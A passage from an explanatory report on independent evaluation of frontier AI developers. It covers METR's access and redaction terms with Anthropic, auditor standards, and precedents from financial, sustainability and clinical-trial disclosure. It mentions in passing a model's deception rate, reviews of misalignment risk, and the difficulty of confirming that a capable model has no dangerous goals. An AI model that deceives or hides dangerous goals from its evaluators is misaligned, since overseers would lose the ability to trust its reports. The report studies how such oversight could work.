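However, any company could withdraw without the public finding out if it did so before approving the use of its information. METR acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". If six companies had joined and the two with the most alarming results had left, readers would have seen a report on four companies and might have taken the findings as typical of the industry. There is no evidence that this happened, but the terms would have kept it from the public.

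METR also noted a redaction only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on the risk, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR says that its work depends on good relationships with developers and that this affected its decisions. So if METR doesn't criticise a particular company in the report, that is weak evidence in the company's favour.

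### Employee-like access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to Kanehiro Akinai's Japanese-language news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of METR's risk analysis. It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes.

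Five days later METR published a review that still followed the old terms. Jurkovic and colleagues had begun reviewing the misalignment section of the August report before the announcement. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but did neither. They made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but didn't alter their conclusions.

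A veto matters even when a company doesn't use it, because the public sees only the reviews that the company allows. If Anthropic had blocked this review, readers might never have learned that it existed.

On 5 November METR published two more documents. Anthropic could redact non-public information from them, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. One document reviewed the August report's section on automated research, drawing on a private version of the report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

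The private version of Anthropic's report was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its central estimate in private was just under two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was defensible, but it didn't show readers how close the estimate was to two.

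### An assessment with most of the evidence removed

The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it reviewed confidential evidence but did not repeat Anthropic's tests.

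Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but said that estimate was substantially uncertain.

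Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. Readers can examine the benchmark analysis but can't see much of what persuaded METR, which says they have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of the conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic's reason may be sincere, since Amodei has called for the industry to slow down, but the redactions also protect its commercial lead.

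METR discloses such gaps in a redaction summary statement at the start of its reports. The statement covers whether a company could remove material, whether it did, and whether METR's conclusions depended on what is missing.

| Document (2026) | What companies could do | What the statement tells readers |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May | Withhold or redact non-public facts about themselves | No redacted information was important to the conclusions, except where noted |
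| Misalignment review, 20 October | Veto the review or redact any part | Anthropic made no redactions |
| Automated research review, 5 November | Redact non-public information | The review describes every redaction that was important to the conclusions |
| Acceleration assessment, 5 November | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence; a table lists what METR could and couldn't discuss |

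Without these statements, a reader might give the four documents equal weight. But the evaluator decides which redactions are important, and METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. A statement's usefulness also depends on its wording. "Larch redacted the number of refusals, which affects how we interpret its score" would alert any reader to the problem with the biology test, but "Larch redacted some details of its scoring" probably wouldn't alert anyone.

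### Common terms for evaluators

Companies and evaluators usually negotiate these terms one contract at a time and keep them confidential. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, is the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, according to Brundage and colleagues. They describe four of its main provisions:

- An evaluator's payment shouldn't depend on its findings.
- Evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.
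- Evaluators should choose their own metrics, elicitation methods and criteria for success.
- Readers should learn who did the evaluation, what it covered, and what limits the company placed on access and publication.

The third provision would help an evaluator avoid reproducing Larch's 48%. If enough evaluators insisted on the same terms, a company would also have more trouble finding one that accepts worse conditions. Disclosing limits on publication is the weak point, because a company that blocks a review also blocks the disclosure in it. A better rule would have evaluators announce each engagement at the start, so that outsiders could ask about any review that never appeared.

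Developers still mostly decide whether to invite outside reviewers. The Frontier Model Forum's technical report on third-party assessments (2025) describes them as a way to confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise, but only "where appropriate". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August risk report, but Mowshowitz notes that it hadn't. METR's reviews of that edition therefore depended on Anthropic's willingness to take part.

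Governments could make checking less dependent on companies' goodwill. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advises states on how to implement laws like California's SB 53. That law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies a role in verifying their claims.

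So far, the rules rely more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. SB 53 requires large developers to report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but doesn't require them to use any, so a company could comply by reporting that it used none. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They present SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later policies. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so weak verification in California could easily spread.

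### Payment, access and too few reviewers

An auditor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit, people to wait before moving between audit firms and developers, and audit firms to avoid relying on any one client. Other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, all paying the same, would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15% and eleven to keep each below 10%. METR counted only twelve companies with published safety frameworks.

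METR avoids the problem by accepting no payment for its risk assessments, though it does take free access and tokens. It can afford this because it raised funding commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its list of updates. But METR's account of the *Frontier Risk Report* suggests that needing a company's permission can influence an evaluator much as needing its money would. A legal right of access would probably fix that, at least in part, because a developer couldn't punish a critical evaluator by shutting it out. Changing who pays wouldn't.

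Deep access also has drawbacks. The six METR staff at Anthropic work in its offices, near people whose decisions they judge, and may come to share their views. Confidential material is also a target for attackers wherever it is stored. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and had tried to reach internal data in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. These risks are reasons for strict security and for rotating staff. Shallow access would still be worse, because METR needed the private version of the August report to see how uncertain Anthropic was.

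There are also very few people who can do this work. The November assessment took about 28 person-weeks to answer one question about one company. Repeating it twice a year for twelve developers would take about 670 person-weeks a year, or roughly 14 people working full time, and would not cover biological weapons or misalignment. Many qualified experts work for developers or own shares in them.

The Carnegie report suggests how small this field is. Since working on it, one writer has moved to Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives developers' confidential summaries, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers as auditors, and letting people with conflicts of interest do limited technical work if they disclose them and don't lead the audit.

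Liability could make the shortage worse. A developer might sue an auditor whose honest findings hurt its share price, and audit firms are usually much smaller than the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will refuse to audit the riskiest systems, which most need checking. They propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. They don't want blanket immunity, because it could leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm that the audit should have prevented.

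### Signing for an immature science

An outsider's sign-off may give readers more confidence than the underlying methods deserve, which is one reason Cotra wants companies to produce better evidence before anyone verifies their claims. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors have no universally accepted criteria for frontier AI that are detailed enough. METR's team had eleven weeks and unusually good access but still couldn't confidently say whether Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and readers wouldn't learn of that uncertainty from a certificate that said "independently assessed".

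The immaturity of alignment science matters more for some attestations than for others. It would hardly matter if an auditor were confirming that Larch's filter screened at least 99% of conversations on every platform in July. But nobody can yet confirm in the same way that a highly capable model has no dangerous goals. Developers will naturally prefer to advertise broad statements, such as "an independent auditor agrees that our risk is very low", which auditors are least able to support.

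Auditors should therefore sign narrow factual claims and publish their views on overall risk separately, with their reasons and any disagreements within the team. Each attestation should state its assurance level, the systems and dates it covers, what the auditor couldn't examine, and which changes would make it lapse. If Larch replaced its filter on 1 August, the finding about July would still be true, but readers would know that the auditor hadn't checked the new filter.

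## What do financial, sustainability and clinical trial disclosure rules teach?

Accountants have audited companies since the 19th century, and regulators in several industries have spent decades deciding what companies must disclose. Some researchers want AI developers to borrow from these systems. Brundage and colleagues see financial auditing as a partial model and compare system cards to financial statements. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes that evaluators register their test plans in advance, as drug companies do for clinical trials.

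### Financial reporting

A company listed on a US stock exchange must publish its revenue, profits, debts and cash flow under common accounting rules, so that investors can compare it with other companies. Its chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify the reports and can go to prison for knowingly signing a false one.

The company reports every quarter, with a fuller report each year. It generally has four business days to announce major events between reports, such as a change of auditor. *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a proposal from the SEC, the US stock market regulator, would let companies file half-yearly reports instead of quarterly ones. The half-yearly reports would be due 40 or 45 days after the period ends, according to Mondaq's *SEC proposes amendments to permit optional semiannual reporting by public companies*. Four accounting professors argue in Knowledge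 at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

The proposal wouldn't replace the four-day announcements. Those are the more useful precedent for AI, because even Anthropic's policy has no deadline for announcing a failed safeguard.

An independent auditor checks a company's annual accounts. At larger companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and theft, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment.

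#### When auditors fail

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron was paying Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore sometimes auditing work it had helped design, and it risked losing a lot of income if it objected.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted this kind of consulting and introduced the executives' certificates and the audits of internal controls. The act also set up a body to inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

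Even after these reforms, the inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for lax attention to detail and for box-ticking that could miss systemic problems. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion it claimed to hold turned out to be missing, although its auditor had approved earlier accounts. Brundage and colleagues conclude that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. Much of the public still believes that a clean audit rules fraud out.

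Relying on a company's own staff can be worse. Brundage and colleagues describe how the US aviation regulator let Boeing certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. The Boeing employees who certified them were supposed to represent the regulator, but 39% of those surveyed felt undue pressure from managers and 29% feared consequences for raising safety concerns. One 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. OpenAI's internal dissenters could face similar pressure.

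#### Did the rules improve conduct?

*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 papers, found that financial reporting quality seemed to have improved since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but that the evidence that the act caused the improvement was weak. Most listed companies came under the law at about the same time, so researchers had few others to compare them with.

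Mining provides better evidence. Since 2010, US law has required listed companies that own mines to include their safety violations in their financial reports, even though the government already published those records elsewhere. In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared these companies' mines with mines not covered by the requirement. The requirement reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by about 13%, and lowered productivity by a little under 1%.

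So publishing a fact where investors and executives will see it can change a company's conduct, even if the fact was already public. This is a good argument for including incidents in a developer's main safety report, and none of the five main AI proposals fully requires developers to do this. But an AI company owned by a few committed investors might respond less than a listed mining company.

#### Controls transfer better than accounts

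The audit of internal controls is probably the most useful part of this system for AI, because the auditor tests whether a control works in practice. An AI version should cover the whole period since the last report. Suppose Larch has a filter on five platforms, but the filter is off on one of them for 48 weeks of the year. An auditor who checks 25 random combinations of platform and week has a more than 99% chance of finding the failure.

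However, the auditor needs a complete list of platforms. Anthropic hadn't considered its contractor platforms a source of risk, so an auditor who sampled from the company's own list might never have looked at them.

The accounts themselves are a weaker model, because AI risk has no agreed unit. An accountant can add up the debts of 50 subsidiaries because they are all in dollars, and can tell when the total is wrong. But adding Larch's 45% on a biology test to a 5% rate of deception doesn't give the company's total risk, so certifying a risk rating of "low" wouldn't provide the same assurance as certifying a profit.

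### Sustainability reporting

Sustainability reports, usually published once a year, cover matters such as carbon emissions, workplace injuries and pay. The three most important sets of standards differ mainly over which facts are material, meaning important enough that a company must include them.

| Standard | A fact is material if it concerns | Who has to use it |
|---|---|---|
| GRI (Global Reporting Initiative) | The company's significant effects on people, the economy and the environment | Mostly voluntary |
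| ISSB (International Sustainability Standards Board) | Risks and opportunities that could affect the company's finances | Companies in countries that adopt it |
| EU sustainability reporting directive | Either of these ("double materiality") | Large companies |

Larch's chat assistant gives 200 unsafe replies about suicide every week. These replies would be material under GRI's definition because they could lead to deaths. Under the ISSB's definition, they would be material only if they could affect Larch's finances through lawsuits or lost customers. Frontier safety reports need something closer to GRI's definition, since most of the people a dangerous model could harm aren't investors in the company.

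The EU recently narrowed its sustainability reporting directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). The previous version covered large companies that met two of three criteria, including 250 employees and €50 million in turnover, as Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* explains. Nexio Projects' *Omnibus I is finalised* (2026) estimates that about 80% of the companies once covered no longer have to report. Many of the remaining companies will publish their first reports in 2028.

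The amendments also dropped planned industry-specific standards and gave companies more rights to withhold information, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. AI rules could shrink in the same way before most companies have written a report. Company size is also a poor guide to danger in AI, because a developer with 300 employees could train a model as capable as a much larger competitor's.

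The EU directive requires an outside check, but only at the level of limited assurance. GRI recommends outside checks but doesn't require them, and the ISSB lets each country decide.

#### Why ratings of the same company disagree

Investors often rely on agencies that rate companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Credit ratings correlate at 0.99, partly because credit agencies all try to predict whether a borrower will fail to repay.

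Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, worked out how each agency combined its scores, and then split the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases |
| Scope | 38% | One agency counts lobbying, another ignores it |
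| Weight | 6% | Both count lobbying, but one thinks it matters more |

Differences in weights explain only a small share of the disagreement among ESG ratings. If AI ratings are similar, agreeing on weights would remove little of their disagreement, though reweighting can reverse the order of two AI developers with similar scores, as it did with OpenAI and Google on the Transparency Index. Raters would do better to compare how they mark the same item. For instance, one might credit Larch for mentioning a biology test, while another gives credit only if Larch reports how many questions the model refused.

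They also found a "rater effect": an agency that gives a company a high score in one category tends to give it high scores in others. This explained 15% of the variation in category scores. The same could happen to an AI developer with a good reputation, so rating organisations should consider having different people grade different sections of a report without seeing one another's marks.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose making every rating agency use the same method, because this would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. In an earlier paper, Berg and colleagues did see benefits in harmonising what companies disclose. Both positions make sense for AI. Developers should publish the same kinds of facts, and raters should remain free to disagree about what those facts mean.

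#### Do cleaner companies disclose more?

Studies disagree on whether companies that pollute more also disclose more about the environment. Patten (2002), in *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, examined 131 US companies and found that those with worse toxic emissions tended to disclose more. Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, studied 191 companies in polluting industries and found that the cleaner ones disclosed more.

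The studies measured disclosure differently, which may explain the conflict. A heavy polluter may discuss the environment at length in its annual report because it has a lot to explain. Clarkson and colleagues looked only at voluntary disclosures and gave most of the credit for hard facts, such as emissions figures, that a heavy polluter would find difficult to imitate. By analogy, the length of a system card is probably a poor guide to a developer's conduct, and whether the developer publishes specific, checkable facts may be a better guide.

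Researchers could do these studies because US factories report their toxic emissions to the government separately from what their owners publish for investors. AI has no equivalent register of harm, and too few companies for a similar study. However, a regulator overseeing only 12 developers could read every report closely, which would be impossible for the thousands of companies that publish sustainability reports.

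### Clinical trials

US law requires a trial's sponsor, the organisation responsible for it, to register the trial on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The sponsor must post a summary of the results within 12 months of collecting the main data, whether or not the treatment worked, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains. The rules cover many trials of drugs and medical devices, but not the earliest stage of drug testing.

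Many researchers also use the CONSORT checklist, which STREAM cites as a precedent, when they write up a trial for a journal. The latest version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), lists 30 items that a report should include. A diagram in the report shows how many patients joined, dropped out and entered the final analysis.

Registry staff review the posted results for quality. The FDA, the US drug regulator, enforces the law and can fine a sponsor about $10,000 for each day results are late.

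#### The missing antidepressant trials

Before the FDA approves a drug, the manufacturer must send the agency the results of all later-stage trials, including those that failed. In 2008, Erick Turner and his colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published. According to the journals, 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA considered only 51% successful. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* notes that the drugs' average effect was 32% larger in the published trials than in the full set.

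*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four newer drugs.

| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Negative trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Average effect in the FDA's files (standardised) | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
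| Exaggeration | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The exaggeration halved in absolute terms, but the newer drugs also had smaller effects, so relative to those effects it fell only from about a third to about a fifth. For one drug, vilazodone, journals published both successful trials and none of the five unsuccessful ones.

The trials came from a single class of drugs, and the study can't show that the new rules caused the improvement. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* found a similar change for neuropsychiatric drugs. Before the law applied, researchers either didn't publish or misleadingly presented 17 of the 29 trials without a positive result. Afterwards, they did so with one of six. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

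#### A law that many sponsors ignored

The reporting law dates from 2007, but its detailed rules took effect only in 2017. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre) covers the first 4,209 trials due under those rules. By September 2019, sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of them and at any time for 63.8%. Companies did better than universities and other non-industry sponsors, and large, experienced sponsors did much better than small ones. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31.4% on time.

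DeVito and colleagues suggested that sponsors ignored the law because the FDA didn't appear to be enforcing it. A year's delay could in theory lead to more than $3.6 million in fines, but a sponsor that doesn't expect to be fined has little reason to care about the amount.

The situation has improved a little at best. The FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the law still had no results, although it may have counted trials differently from DeVito and colleagues. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily.

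Posting trial results in a registry doesn't guarantee that a journal article will match them. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) examined late-stage trials in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy with the registry in 74% of cases. Without the registry, though, outsiders would have had nothing to compare the articles with.

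#### What CONSORT changed

Lucy Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete reports on 25 of 27 measures, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. For example, their articles were 81% more likely to explain properly how researchers hid the next patient's treatment from the staff enrolling patients. Without that precaution, staff might steer healthier patients towards the new drug.

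None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, so better journals may simply have been more likely to endorse the checklist. Three people who wrote the review also led CONSORT's development. Reporting remained inadequate even in journals that endorsed the checklist, and endorsement often meant little more than a line in the instructions to authors. By 2018 dozens of journals also required authors to submit a completed checklist, according to *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*. STREAM will probably have a similarly modest effect unless someone checks that developers follow it.

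#### Where AI differs from medicine

Carro and colleagues argue that AI developers have the same incentive as drug companies to publish flattering results. They point out that recent system cards contain very little information about whether the developer ran tests it did not report.

The comparison is sound, but drug companies have a reason to run efficacy trials well that AI developers don't have when they test for dangerous abilities. Careless work usually makes a real effect harder to see, which hurts a drug company trying to show that its drug works but helps an AI developer trying to show that its model *can't* do something dangerous.

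Reporting of drug side effects is therefore a closer parallel. According to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, companies hid suicidal behaviour among people taking antidepressants by recording it as "emotional lability" or treatment failure, or by listing the patients as drop-outs. Larch did something similar, though less sinister, when it recorded refusals as wrong answers.

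Drugs also change more slowly than AI models. A pill approved in 2011 has the same active ingredient today, so results posted a year after a trial are still useful. But Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 in under eight months, so a 12-month deadline would be far too long for AI. Developers should publish test results before or at release.

AI tests can also contain hazardous details, unlike failed antidepressant trials. This justifies keeping some details confidential, but not hiding that a test took place.

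Turner and his colleagues could find the missing trials only because the FDA already had the full results. The EU's AI Office receives developers' unredacted reports and could compare these with what developers publish in the same way, as long as developers have to tell it about every relevant test.

### Features that developers could copy now

Developers could adopt most of the useful features without waiting for a new law or a unit of risk.

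| Feature | Version for AI | What it wouldn't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Registration in advance, from clinical trials | A dated plan and pass condition for each dangerous capability test | A bad test that the developer registers and then follows |
| CONSORT's patient diagram | The number of tests planned, started, abandoned and published, with reasons | Tests that the developer should have planned but didn't |
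| Audits of internal controls | Outside checks of safeguards on a random sample of platforms and weeks | Failures on platforms missing from the list |
| Prompt notice of major events, from finance | An announcement within days when an important safeguard fails | Failures that nobody has noticed |
| Safety records in the main report, from mining | Serious incidents described in the risk report | Incidents that the developer hasn't found |

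Registration is the best place to start because it takes little effort and developers rarely do it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls the practice "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". According to Manifund's *PRML*, a funding application for a registration tool, none of 635 benchmarks in Evaluation Cards had an entry for preregistration. The applicant stands to benefit from a low figure, and a benchmark's documentation might not mention registrations by its later users. Still, there is little sign that the practice is common.

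Larch's registration for its next biology test could fit on one page. It would identify the model version and state that refusals are switched off. It would also state how Larch will mark any refusals that remain, how many hours staff will spend trying to raise the score, and when they will stop. The pass condition might be that the whole 95% confidence interval falls below 60%, and the registration would specify which safeguards Larch will add if the model fails.

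For its first test, Larch fixed only the 60% trigger in advance. If it had also registered its rule on refusals, outsiders could have objected before anyone knew the score, but registration would have done no good if nobody had objected. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* likewise accepts that registering a plan can't guarantee that a test measures the right thing.

Plans sometimes have to change, especially when a model does something unexpected. Carro and colleagues would let evaluators revise a registered plan if they record and justify the changes. Registration can make projects longer and more stressful, according to *Reproducibility* (2025), although researchers who have tried it generally recommend it.

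If the plan is too hazardous to publish, Larch could send it to a regulator or publish only its hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. An auditor who is later shown the plan can recalculate the code to confirm that nobody has altered the file. Larch could still write ten plans, publish ten hashes and reveal only the most convenient plan, so each registration should carry a public number and the name of the test, and Larch should have to account for every number.

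Larch could also register a prediction of the model's score. GovAI's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* suggests that a regulator could require more thorough testing from a developer that predicts its results badly. If Larch expects 30% and the model scores 55%, the model stays below the 60% trigger, but Larch evidently understands the model less well than it thought.

Where experts disagree about the right scoring rule, a developer can publish the result under each reasonable one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* recommends this approach and reports that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent safety finding. If Larch had published 80% and 88% alongside its 48%, readers would have known that the low figure depended entirely on how Larch treated the refusals.

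Clinical trials suggest that many organisations will ignore these rules if nobody enforces them. DeVito and colleagues publicly rank sponsors online by how well they comply. A similar public list for AI would need only about a dozen names, and one person could keep it up to date.
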